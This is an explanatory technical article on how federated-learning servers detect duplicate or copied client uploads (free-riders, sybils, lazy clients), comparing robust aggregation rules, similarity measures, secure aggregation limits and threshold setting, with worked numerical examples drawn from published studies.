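# Detecting duplicate client uploads in federated learning, and how the checks are evaded

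## Why a server would reject duplicate uploads

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train the model on their own records and send the resulting parameters (the numbers that make up the model) to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), along with federated averaging, a procedure for combining the results. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still ranks federated averaging as the most widely used such procedure.

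The server cannot see participants' data, so it cannot confirm that they trained on any. A participant can send back the model it just received, copy somebody else's result, or send the same result from several accounts. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists free-riding and collusion between accounts among the current threats to such systems. One response is a duplicate check, in which the server compares each upload with the model it sent out and with other uploads, and flags any that are too similar.

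### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current parameters, the *global model*, to a random selection of participants, the *clients*. Each client makes a few passes over its own data, adjusting the parameters after every small batch of examples, and returns the result, its *upload*. The server then averages the uploads, weighting each by the number of examples behind it:

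$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $w_{t+1}^k$ is the upload of client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total for all clients in the round. For most purposes it is handier to work with the *update*, meaning the upload minus the global model, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The weights add up to 1, so the same average becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

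and the sum on the right is the step that the server takes in that round.

Take a model with only two parameters, currently at (1.0, 2.0), and five clients with 100 examples each.

| Client | Upload | Update |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.4, 1.8) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| B | (1.6, 2.0) | (0.6, 0.0) |
| C | (1.3, 1.7) | (0.3, −0.3) |
| D | (1.7, 2.1) | (0.7, 0.1) |
| E | (1.5, 1.9) | (0.5, −0.1) |

Every client has a weight of one fifth. The average update is (0.5, −0.1), and the new global model is (1.5, 1.9).

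The weights are themselves a weak point, because each client declares its own $n_k$. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) note in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that a client can inflate $n_k$ by generating more data or cloning the data it has.

### Three kinds of copy

**Copies of the global model.** A *free-rider* is a client that skips training and fakes its upload to get the final model. The easiest fake is a copy of the current global model. If client E returns (1.0, 2.0) unchanged, its update is zero and the server's step shrinks from (0.5, −0.1) to (0.4, −0.08), which is 80% of the step the other four clients would have produced without E. If E also claims 400 examples instead of 100, it holds half of the total weight, and the step falls to 50% of that size. The step's direction still comes from the clients that trained, so E mainly slows training and deprives the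 model of whatever it would have learned from E's data. A server that recognises the zero update can restore the full step by leaving E out and averaging the other four updates.

Zeros can come from crashed machines as well as free-riders. In the system analysed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the server enters a zero vector for any client whose message fails to arrive, so a crashed machine has the same effect as a free-rider. Zeros can also make a server stop training too early, because some servers stop when the average size of the updates falls below a limit, and zero updates lower that average even though the model has not improved. A free-rider who expects a check will add noise to the copy, and this disguise needs separate treatment.

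**Copies within one party's uploads.** *Sybils* are several client accounts run by one adversary. Suppose that A to D are honest, with an average update of (0.5, −0.1), and that the adversary sends the opposite, (−0.5, 0.1). With one account, it reduces the server's step to (0.3, −0.06). With four accounts sending the same update, it stops training, and a fifth reverses the direction. The extra accounts add no new data, but the weighted mean counts every copy of the update.

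Sybils do not have to send identical updates. A 2020 follow-up by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, distinguishes "clones", which train on the same dataset, from "act-alikes", which train on different datasets, and "clowns", whose updates come from no dataset. Newer attacks still use sybils. In the default setup of *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 20 of the 50 clients are malicious, and each of those has five sybils. The resulting 100 sybils train on images that the attacker has altered.

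**Copies of an honest client's upload.** A *lazy client* copies another client's upload instead of training. If A sends D's upload instead of its own, the average update moves from (0.5, −0.1) to (0.56, −0.04), with D's data now carrying two fifths of the weight and A's data none. This kind of copy is the hardest to object to based on the upload alone, because the copied numbers are correct. The harm is that one data source is over-represented, and it grows with the number of copiers and with the differences between clients.

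Copying an honest client's upload also takes more access than the other two. Fung and colleagues assume that an adversary sees only the global model, not individual honest updates. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) assumes an adversary who may know everything, and describes an attack called *mimic* in which all hostile clients copy the same honest client's upload in every round. In practice, the copier needs an intercepted message, a leak, or the original client's help. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that nobody can filter out a mimic because it is indistinguishable from a real client. That is true when a server examines one upload alone, but it can easily notice that two uploads are identical, although the comparison does not reveal which account did the training.

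### Two accounts against one honest client

The case for looking at sybils in particular rests on a small 2018 experiment by Fung and colleagues. They trained a one-layer classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ten honest clients each held the images of a single digit. The adversary added clients whose data consisted of 1s labelled as 7s. Training ran for 3,000 rounds, and in each round every client computed its update from 50 randomly sampled images. The attack success rate is the share of 1s in the test set that the final model classified as 7s.

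| | No sybils | One sybil | Two sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on the digit 1 | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on the other digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Two sybil accounts out of twelve clients were enough to make the model stop recognizing the digit 1. Only one honest client held any true 1s, so the sybils outnumbered it two to one on that digit, and updates from the other nine honest clients had almost no effect on it. Accuracy on the remaining digits dropped by only 1.4 percentage points.

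The split of one digit per client is about as extreme as possible, and it makes the attack look stronger than it would under a more even split. If all ten clients had held some 1s, two sybils would have faced ten opponents instead of one. But the mechanism does not depend on the split. An adversary has to outnumber the honest clients that hold data on its target, and it can keep adding accounts where they are easy to create.

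### What an outlier filter assumes

Much of the older work on hostile uploads deals with uploads that lie far from all the others, rather than duplicates. Averaging doesn't protect against these because, as Blanchard and colleagues proved, a single client who knows the other updates can force any weighted average to any value. With five equally weighted clients and a target $U$, the attacker sends $5U$ minus the sum of the other four updates.

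An *outlier filter* is an aggregation rule that discounts uploads far from the rest. The obvious candidate picks the upload with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, and Blanchard and colleagues show how colluders beat it: all but one of them send remote uploads that drag the centre of the group away, and the last one sits at the new centre. Their own rule, Krum, therefore looks at near neighbours only. With $n$ clients, of which the server allows for $f$ hostile ones, each update $V_i$ receives the score

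$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $i \to j$ means that $V_j$ is one of the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. A variant, Multi-Krum, throws out the $f$ updates with the highest scores and averages what remains.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values that clients sent for each parameter. The trimmed mean removes the largest fraction $\beta$ and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values, with $\beta$ below one half, and averages the rest.

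The proof for Krum requires $2f+2 < n$ and honest updates drawn independently from one distribution. *Cronus* (2019), a proposal for robust collaborative learning, describes the intuition that benign updates lie close to each other. Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, say that outlier filters in general rest on the same premise, that hostile updates differ more from honest ones than honest ones differ from each other.

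Whether the premise holds depends on the data. They are *IID* when every client's examples come from the same distribution, and *non-IID* when the distributions differ, as they do between a children's hospital and a heart clinic. Erbani and colleagues show why the difference matters for classifiers. A client's gradient, the direction in which its data push the parameters, is approximately

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_i \approx \sum_c p_i^c\, \mu^c$$

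where $p_i^c$ is the share of class $c$ in the client's data and $\mu^c$ is the average gradient for that class. Clients with different mixtures of classes push in different directions, and in the MNIST experiment above each honest client pushed along one class gradient and no other.

Suppose a model has one parameter and five honest clients send updates of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, which average 20. Two sybils both send 34. The server correctly assumes $f = 2$ hostile clients out of $n = 7$, so the condition $2f+2<n$ holds. Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the three nearest other updates. Each sybil's update is at distance 0 from the other sybil's, 4 from the update of 30 and 6 from the update of 40, so it scores 0 + 16 + 36 = 52. The honest update of 20 scores 100 + 100 + 196 = 396.

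| Rule | Result (honest average: 20) |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 24 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 25.6 |
| Median | 30 |
| Multi-Krum | 31.6 |
| Krum | 34 |

Every filter does worse than no filter. Multi-Krum discards the honest clients at 0 and 10 and keeps both sybils. This happens because Krum scores each upload only by its distance to its nearest neighbours, which protects against remote colluders but favours any upload submitted along with a similar one. If the honest updates are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 instead, a sybil at 34 scores 313 and the client at 20 scores 6, so Krum rejects the sybil as intended.

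Karimireddy and colleagues tested the mimic attack with 25 clients, five of which copied one honest client. On IID data, every aggregation rule they tried stayed above 90% accuracy. On non-IID data, the plain average still reached 92.73%, but the median fell to 64.27% and Krum to 37.33%. These filters can lose accuracy even when nobody attacks. In a separate test on MNIST with 20 honest clients and unevenly sized classes, the plain average reached 98.75% on non-IID data, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%, because the filters favored updates from clients who held the common digits.

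Fung and colleagues tested the same family of rules against up to nine sybils in the one-digit-per-client setting. Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all failed as the number of sybils grew, even though the server had set $f$ to the true number. Multi-Krum removed honest clients because their updates varied more than the sybils' did. Its failure with nine sybils and ten honest clients does not contradict Krum's proof, which requires $n > 2f+2$, because $n$ is 19 and $2f+2$ is 20. But it shows that Krum can fail badly just outside that bound. With these numbers, Krum would compare each update with its eight nearest neighbours, so nine exact copies would each score zero, the best possible score, whatever they contained.

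Unlike an outlier filter such as Krum, a duplicate check treats too much agreement between uploads as suspicious. Fung and colleagues expected sybils with a common target to send updates that resemble each other more than honest updates do, so they built FoolsGold, a defence that reduces the weight of clients whose updates are similar. This premise is strongest on non-IID data, where outlier filters are weakest. On IID data, honest clients' updates are more alike, which helps Krum but makes a duplicate check more prone to *false alarms*, in which the server flags or down-weights honest clients as copies. The check also has to read each upload separately, so it can't be used with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that hides individual updates from the server.

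### Exact copies and near-duplicates

The work needed to compare uploads depends on how clients train. McMahan and colleagues allow each client to compute a single step from its entire dataset. The update is then a fixed function of the global model and the data, so two accounts with the same data send the same numbers. Fung and colleagues point out that duplicates are easy to detect in this case. An equality test is enough, though it would also flag two honest clients with identical datasets.

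Federated averaging normally has clients take many small steps. A client that makes $E$ passes over $n_k$ examples in batches of size $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps, so five passes over 600 examples in batches of 10 take 300 steps. Each step starts where the previous one ended and uses a different batch, so two sybils that train on the same file of mislabelled 1s will finish at different parameters if they batch the data at random. Smaller batches move those final parameters further apart, and an adversary can ignore the server's prescribed batch size.

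An equality test catches only a client that copied the numbers exactly, and that client can evade it by changing the last decimal of one parameter. Sybils that train on shared data produce similar but not identical uploads, and so may two honest clients with similar data. The server therefore has to look for *near-duplicates*, which are uploads closer than a set threshold to the global model or to another upload. However, the distances between sybils can overlap with those between honest clients.

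## Measuring how close two uploads are

To find near-duplicates, the server must measure how far apart two uploads are. Each of the usual measures misses some kinds of copy. Below, $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the updates of two clients, each a list of $d$ numbers. The *norm*, or length, of an update is written $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### Hashes, distances and angles

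**Hash.** A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string. The server stores one string per upload and looks for

$$h(w_i) = h(w_j)$$

If the server adds the global model's hash to its list of upload hashes, it also catches free-riders who return that model unchanged. Two uploads with the same hash are almost certainly identical, but like any equality test, comparing hashes misses a copy with a single altered bit.

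**Euclidean distance.** The straight-line distance between two updates is

$$\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{d} (\Delta_{i,m} - \Delta_{j,m})^2}$$

Altering the last bit of an upload barely changes this distance, but rescaling the upload changes it noticeably. Suppose two sybils that the server weights equally both want to push the model along $a$. If they send $0.5a$ and $1.5a$ instead of $a$ twice, the server's average is the same, but the distance between their uploads rises from 0 to $\lVert a \rVert$. Honest clients' updates also differ in scale. A single training step produces an update equal to the gradient times the learning rate (the step size), so doubling the learning rate doubles the update.

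The **norm of the update**, $\lVert \Delta_i \rVert = \lVert w_i - w_t \rVert$, is the Euclidean distance between an upload and the global model. It is zero for an unchanged copy of the global model, but adding a little noise raises it, and an honest client with a low learning rate may also have a small norm.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, use the same score to find uploads that are too far from the global model. Their server computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all clients' scores in a round and removes clients that score above $\mu + \lambda\sigma$, where the operator picks the constant $\lambda$. There is no lower limit, so a copy of the global model passes with the best possible score, 0. A server that already computes these norms could screen for such copies by adding a lower limit.

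**Cosine similarity.** The cosine of the angle between two updates is

$$\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

where the dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Rescaling cancels out. Fung and colleagues chose the cosine for FoolsGold for this reason: sybils can change the size of an update at no cost, whereas turning it away from the target weakens the attack. They also wanted a measure that didn't depend on clients' learning rates, which the server does not control. That independence is exact for a single step. Over many steps, a different learning rate takes the client along a slightly different path, so the direction changes too. The argument about direction also holds only for one sybil at a time, because several sybils can turn their updates in ways that cancel in the average.

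The table compares an update $a$ of norm 1 with five possible second uploads.

| Second update | Same hash | Euclidean distance from $a$ | Its own norm | Cosine with $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of $a$ | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy with one last bit altered | no | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Copy multiplied by 2.5 | no | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Perpendicular update of norm 1 | no | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
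| Zero (the global model returned) | no | 1 | 0 | undefined |

The enlarged copy is further from the original in Euclidean distance than an unrelated update is. Cosine similarity handles that case correctly, but it is undefined when a client returns the global model unchanged, because the calculation divides by zero. Software that replaces the undefined value with 0 would make this free-rider look unrelated to every other client. A server therefore needs to check the norm as well as the cosine. *Detecting Free-Riders in Federated Learning Using an Ensemble of Similarity Distance Metrics* (Arisdakessian, Wahab and colleagues, 2024) combines several distance measures into one detector.

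### Subtracting the global model first

Clients may send full parameters $w_i$ instead of updates $\Delta_i$. Comparing the parameters directly changes the cosine similarity a great deal but leaves the Euclidean distance the same, because the global model cancels in the subtraction: $w_i - w_j = \Delta_i - \Delta_j$.

Take a global model of norm 100 and two clients whose updates have norm 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to the global model. The cosine between the updates is 0. The inner product of the two full models is $100^2 + 0 = 10{,}000$, and each has norm $\sqrt{10{,}001}$, so the cosine between them is

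$$\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}001} \approx 0.9999$$

More generally, let the global model have norm $G$ and let both updates have norm $g$, a cosine of $c$ between them, and no component along the global model. Then

$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = 1 - \frac{g^2 (1 - c)}{G^2 + g^2}$$

With $G = 100$ and $g = 1$, identical updates give 1 and exactly opposite updates give 0.9998, so the full range is only 0.0002 wide. If the updates shrink to norm 0.01 late in training, the range shrinks to about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, which is less than single-precision arithmetic can resolve near 1.

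Han and colleagues take cosines between full models, comparing each client's model with the last global model and with the client's own previous upload. They tried alarm thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. This suits their purpose of detecting models that have been replaced by very different ones, but a duplicate check based on the same cosines would flag nearly every honest client.

Decentralised learning has no server. Each participant (a *node*) averages its model with those of its neighbours and continues training from the result. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, built SybilWall, a version of FoolsGold for this setting. A node never sees the averaged model its neighbour started from, so it cannot work out the neighbour's update and has to compare full models. They assume that an adversary lacks the computing power to train separately for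 each of its sybils, so all of them start from the same averaged model. A federated learning server sends out the starting model, so it can work out each client's update and does not need to compare full models.

### Which coordinates to compare

When a check compares all $d$ coordinates, a copier can evade it by changing parameters that have little effect on the model's predictions. The edges of an MNIST image are black in almost every example, so the weights attached to those pixels are parameters of this kind. A sybil can fill them with large random numbers, which lowers its cosine similarity with the other sybils and leaves the attack intact. One defense is to weight coordinates by importance.

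Fung and colleagues compared only the output layer, the last set of weights before the prediction. They reasoned that the size of a weight there maps directly to its influence on the predicted class, whereas earlier layers are harder to interpret. Comparing one layer also takes less computation. In SqueezeNet, one of their networks, the output layer for ten classes holds about 5,000 of the 727,000 parameters. However, the check therefore ignores more than 99% of the upload. A lazy client could copy someone else's model, retrain the output layer for a few steps on its own data and pass. Honest clients are also more likely to be wrongly flagged, since the output layer depends heavily on which classes a client holds. Two hospitals with the same mix of diagnoses may have similar output layers even if their images differ.

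Han and colleagues use the second-to-last layer instead, because its norm was higher than that of most other layers in the networks they examined. Against adversaries who know the defence, they go back to using all the parameters. This is sensible, because an adversary who knows which layer the server checks could disguise just that layer.

A *random projection* shortens the updates while using every coordinate. The server draws a $k \times d$ matrix $R$ of independent normal entries with mean 0 and variance $1/k$, then compares the short vectors $R\Delta_i$. Squared distances are correct on average, with a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/k}$, or about 4.5% for $k = 1{,}000$. For a true cosine of $c$, the standard error of the estimate is roughly $(1 - c^2)/\sqrt{k}$, so the method is most accurate for near-duplicates. With $k = 1{,}000$, the standard error is 0.03 for perpendicular updates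 and 0.0006 at a cosine of 0.99.

The matrix $R$ has to stay secret until the uploads are in. Multiplying by $R$ stretches any change to an update that lies along the rows of $R$ by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$. With a million parameters and $k = 1{,}000$, the factor is about 32, so a copier who knows $R$ could make a tiny change look large. Drawing a new matrix after the upload deadline prevents this. Fung and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a similar approach that measures similarity on random subsets of the updates so that adversaries cannot plan around the check.

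### The cost of comparing every pair

Checking $n$ uploads against the global model takes $n$ comparisons. Checking them against each other takes

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons of $d$ numbers each. For 50 clients that is 1,225 pairs, and for 1,000 clients it is 499,500. With a million parameters, the larger job needs about $5 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications per round, plus 4 GB to hold the uploads at four bytes per number.

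Comparing every pair of uploads is quick at small scale. Fung and colleagues ran the whole FoolsGold calculation for 50 clients in less than 1.5 seconds, using unoptimised Python code. The pairwise cosines were the slowest step on an ordinary processor. But those runs compared either very small models or only the output layer. Storing all 128 million parameters of their largest network, VGGNet11, for 50 clients would take about 26 GB of memory.

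Werthenbach and Pouwelse timed the computation of pairwise cosines for growing numbers of nodes on LeNet-5, a small image classifier with about 60,000 parameters. The time rose with the square of the number of nodes, and the runs used up all their allocated memory. To address this, they split the work so that each node compares only its own neighbours. Their default setup has 99 honest nodes, and no node has more than eight neighbours, so each compares at most 28 pairs.

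An adversary can exploit this by connecting only one sybil to each honest node, so that no honest node ever compares two of them. In SybilWall, each node therefore sends every neighbour its own record and one it has received from another node in each round, favouring records from nodes close by. The originator signs each record so that nobody can alter it on the way. The recipient uses these second-hand records only for comparison and never averages them into its model. The number of comparisons goes up again as the records accumulate, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest dropping old ones if the store gets too large.

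A central server can reduce memory or computation in other ways. Random projection cuts the memory for 1,000 clients from 4 GB to 4 MB when $k = 1{,}000$. But multiplying one update by $R$ takes $kd$ operations, so with fewer than about $2k$ clients, projection takes more computation than comparing all pairs directly. *Locality-sensitive hashing* needs far fewer projections. The server draws, say, 16 random directions and records whether each update points along or against each one, which gives a string of 16 bits. Two updates at an angle $\theta$ (in radians) agree on any one bit with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$. Two updates with a cosine of 0.99 share all 16 bits 48% of the time, while perpendicular updates do so about once in 65,000 times. With ten independent sets of directions, the close pair has a 99.8% chance of matching fully in at least one set. The server computes 160 projections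 per upload and then compares only the pairs that match. This takes less computation than comparing all pairs once there are a few hundred clients, provided that honest updates are not so similar that they match each other too.

### What secure aggregation hides

Many deployments use secure aggregation to stop the server from reading individual uploads, because updates leak data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Such models commonly have at least one parameter per word that changes only if the user typed that word, so the non-zero entries of an update show which words the user typed.

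Their protocol gives the server the sum of the uploads and nothing else about them. Each pair of clients $u$ and $v$ agrees on a random mask $p_{u,v}$, which one adds and the other subtracts, so that $p_{u,v} = -p_{v,u}$. Client $u$ then sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v} p_{u,v} \pmod R$$

where $x_u$ is its upload, converted to whole numbers, and $R$ is larger than any possible sum. When the server adds up the messages, every mask meets its opposite and cancels. Here are three clients with one parameter each and $R = 100$. A and B have sent the same upload.

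| Client | Upload | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +30, +55 | 92 |
| B | 7 | −30, +81 | 58 |
| C | 12 | −55, −81 | 76 |

The messages add up to 226, which is 26 modulo 100, the same as 7 + 7 + 12. But the two copies of 7 arrive as 92 and 58, and with fresh masks they would arrive as two other numbers, so even comparing hashes of the messages would not reveal the duplicates.

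The full protocol adds steps to recover the sum even if up to a third of the phones drop out. Bonawitz and colleagues put its communication at 1.73 times the normal amount for 1,024 users and about a million parameters. The server's computation grows with the square of the number of users. According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), a description of Google's production system, this growth limits each secure aggregation to hundreds of users, and the system runs a separate one for each group of clients.

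Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates, so it cannot compare them in pairs. For example, a sum of (1, 1) could come from two copies of (0.5, 0.5) or from the perpendicular updates (1, 0) and (0, 1). Outlier filters have the same problem. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, note that Krum and similar methods cannot run under secure aggregation, and *CQSA* (2026) likewise describes the server as unable to see individual updates. Fung and colleagues assumed that clients do not use secure aggregation.

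A server that receives several overlapping sums can sometimes compare two clients' uploads. Xhemrishi and colleagues build on FedGT, a scheme in which clients join more than one group and each group runs its own secure aggregation. They choose the groups so that no combination of sums from one round exposes a single client's model, but some combinations can expose the difference between two clients' models. In one of their examples, five clients form three groups: {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. If each client enters the same upload in all its groups, with equal weights, subtracting the third sum from the first leaves client 3's upload minus client 5's, and subtracting the second from the third leaves client 1's minus client 2's. The server could check these two of the ten pairs of clients for copies. FedGT instead tests the group models and infers which clients most likely spoiled them.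 This finds harmful uploads but would miss a lazy client whose copied upload is good.

Repeating the tests over many rounds improves detection but weakens the privacy guarantee. Near the end of training, a client's model barely changes from one round to the next, so sums over different groups in two rounds can act like extra sums from a single round. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave open how to design groups that avoid this.

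### Comparing uploads without reading them

Newer schemes let the server learn distances or angles but not the uploads themselves. They differ in how much they reveal.

*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) gives the server the distance between every pair of gradients. Each client splits its gradient into *secret shares*, pieces that are meaningless until enough of them are combined, and sends one to every other client. The clients use the shares they hold to compute shares of the distances, which the server combines to reconstruct the distances themselves. An error-correcting code lets it do so even when some of the returned shares are wrong. The scheme uses the distances to find each client's nearest neighbours and mix their gradients, but a duplicate check could use them as they are. However, the server learns which clients have similar updates,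 and so probably similar data. Communication is also heavy because each share is as long as the gradient. With 50 clients, each client sends 49 full-length vectors instead of one.

*PRoVeFL* (2026) reveals less. Its servers compute squared distances, inner products and cosines on encrypted updates. To compare two encrypted values $x$ and $y$, they decrypt only $r(x - y)$, where $r$ is a random factor that hides the size of the difference but keeps its sign. If $x$ is the squared distance between two clients and $y$ is the squared threshold, the servers learn only whether the pair is too close. This is nearly the ideal output for a duplicate check, provided the number of comparisons is limited. Otherwise, the servers could repeat the comparison with other thresholds and narrow down the distance as far as they liked.

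Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, uses functional encryption, in which a special key allows its holder to compute one particular function of the encrypted data. Here the function is an inner product with a vector that the server already knows. The server can therefore compare each upload with the global model but not with another client's upload. For each layer $l$ it obtains the length of the client's model along the global model:

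$$V^{(i,l)} = \frac{\langle w_i^{(l)}, w_t^{(l)} \rangle}{\lVert w_t^{(l)} \rVert}$$

Clients also add the same small offset to every parameter, which hardly changes the result. Exact copies produce the same numbers in every layer, but different uploads can too. If the model had a single layer, the two clients with perpendicular updates and a global model of norm 100 would both score exactly 100, and so would a free-rider who returned the global model.

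Lu's server then groups clients into clusters by these numbers and discards the cluster whose members agree least with their centre. A cluster of copies would be kept because its members agree perfectly. Like the outlier filters it replaces, the rule is meant to catch scattered attackers. A duplicate check would have to reverse it and discard the cluster whose members agree most.

Encryption slows these comparisons. Lu trained a small network on MNIST with 20 clients for 100 rounds. This took 28.69 hours with the new scheme and 67.71 hours with ShieldFL, an earlier scheme based on homomorphic encryption (which permits arithmetic on encrypted numbers). With the new scheme, encrypting one model took 28.37 seconds and computing one inner product took 8.97 seconds. An inner product took 30.15 seconds with ShieldFL's encryption. At ShieldFL's speed, comparing all 190 pairs among 20 clients one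 after another would take about 95 minutes per round.

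## Setting the threshold for a near-duplicate

A duplicate check raises a false alarm when two honest updates are closer together than the threshold, and it misses a copy when two copies are further apart than the threshold. A tighter threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. The server can estimate only the false-alarm rate in advance, because an adversary decides how far apart its own copies are. A practical approach is to choose a false-alarm rate, set the threshold to match it, and then find out what the check misses.

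To set the threshold, the server collects distances between clients it believes to be honest and picks a low quantile. If 0.1% of honest pairs are closer than 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per pair. With cosine similarity, the server uses the 99.9% quantile instead. A round with 50 clients has 1,225 pairs, and only about one of them falls beyond the threshold, so a usable estimate needs ten or more rounds.

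### How similar honest updates are

Published measurements of the cosine similarity between honest clients' updates differ. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) covers image classifiers trained by 20 clients. With IID data and 50 local steps per round, honest updates pointed in almost identical directions. They were less alike on non-IID data. With a single local step, their directions varied widely and many cosines were negative.

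*Shielding Federated Learning* (Wan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) also used IID data, with equally large datasets, but found the opposite, with the highest cosine between any two honest updates falling to about 0 after several rounds. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (Charles, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) found that updates from 50 clients per round were almost perpendicular on average, but its main example used non-IID data, consisting of Stack Overflow forum posts divided by author.

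These results are compatible if the measurements come from different stages of training. Suppose every honest update is the sum of a part that all clients share, of length $s$, and a part of its own, of length $e$, which comes from the client's particular data and batches. If the individual parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, then

$$\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}, \qquad \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert = \sqrt{2}\, e$$

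Early in training, when every client's data push the model in the same direction, $s$ might be 3 and $e$ might be 1, which gives a cosine of 0.9. Once the model has learned what the clients' data have in common, $s$ might fall to 0.1 with $e$ still 1, which gives a cosine of 0.01. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases and shrinks only if $e$ does.

Wan and colleagues saw both effects, with normalised Euclidean distances shrinking while cosines fell. They attribute the falling cosines to honest gradients going to zero. Cosine similarity ignores size, so that can't be the whole reason, and the part the gradients share also has to shrink faster than their individual parts. Exact copies keep a cosine of 1 throughout, so on IID data they are easier to tell from honest pairs late in training than in the first rounds.

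### Moving the threshold during training

A fixed Euclidean threshold eventually flags every client if honest updates keep shrinking. In the example above, honest pairs lie about 1.41 apart. If $e$ halves, they lie 0.71 apart, and a threshold of 0.8 that used to flag one pair in a thousand now flags most of them. Updates can shrink this much from one round to the next. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, the learning rate for federated averaging drops from 0.1 to 0.05 after round 200 and to 0.025 after round 500, and each drop roughly halves the updates.

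Gradients usually shrink even without such a schedule. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) shows a client's median gradient norm falling rapidly over the rounds as its predictions improve. But in *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019), where two clients trained on MNIST for 1,000 rounds, the average norm of their updates went to zero only if their data were compatible. It levelled off and even grew when their data conflicted, although the server's own step went to zero in both cases. A threshold that falls on a fixed timetable could therefore end up far too low.

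It is safer to tie the threshold to recent measurements, for example by setting it at 60% of the previous round's median distance. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) does something similar with norms: the median norm in one round becomes the limit on the size of updates in the next. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019) gives a more gradual rule for following any quantile $\gamma$ of the norms:

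$$C \leftarrow C \cdot \exp(-\eta(\bar b - \gamma))$$

Here $C$ is the current limit, $\bar b$ is the fraction of norms at or below it, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The rule could track pairwise distances instead, but it works badly for very low quantiles. With $\gamma = 0.001$ and $\eta = 1$, $C$ falls by 63% in a round where every pair lies below it but rises by only 0.1% in a round where none do, so doubling it would take about 700 rounds. Tracking the median and using a fraction of it as the threshold avoids this problem.

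The server also should not use a low quantile of the current round's distances as the threshold, because by definition 0.1% of the pairs lie below the 0.1% quantile, whether or not anyone has copied. Outlier filters with relative cut-offs have the same defect. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a filter that rejects clients whose cosine similarity is below the mean for the round, so it always rejects somebody unless all the values are equal. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the effect of this defect on AlignIns, another outlier filter. In groups of 4 to 16 updates, its false-positive rate in the first round was between 47.6% and 59.5%, before any malicious behaviour had spread. By contrast, a threshold at 60% of the median distance flags nobody if no two updates are that close.

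### One hundred clients make 4,950 pairs

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but it applies to each pair. One hundred clients make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so the server should expect

$$4{,}950 \times 0.001 \approx 5$$

false matches in every round, even if nobody is cheating. Each client takes part in 99 comparisons and has about a 9% chance of at least one false match (treating the comparisons as independent). Over 500 rounds, the server would record almost 2,500 false matches.

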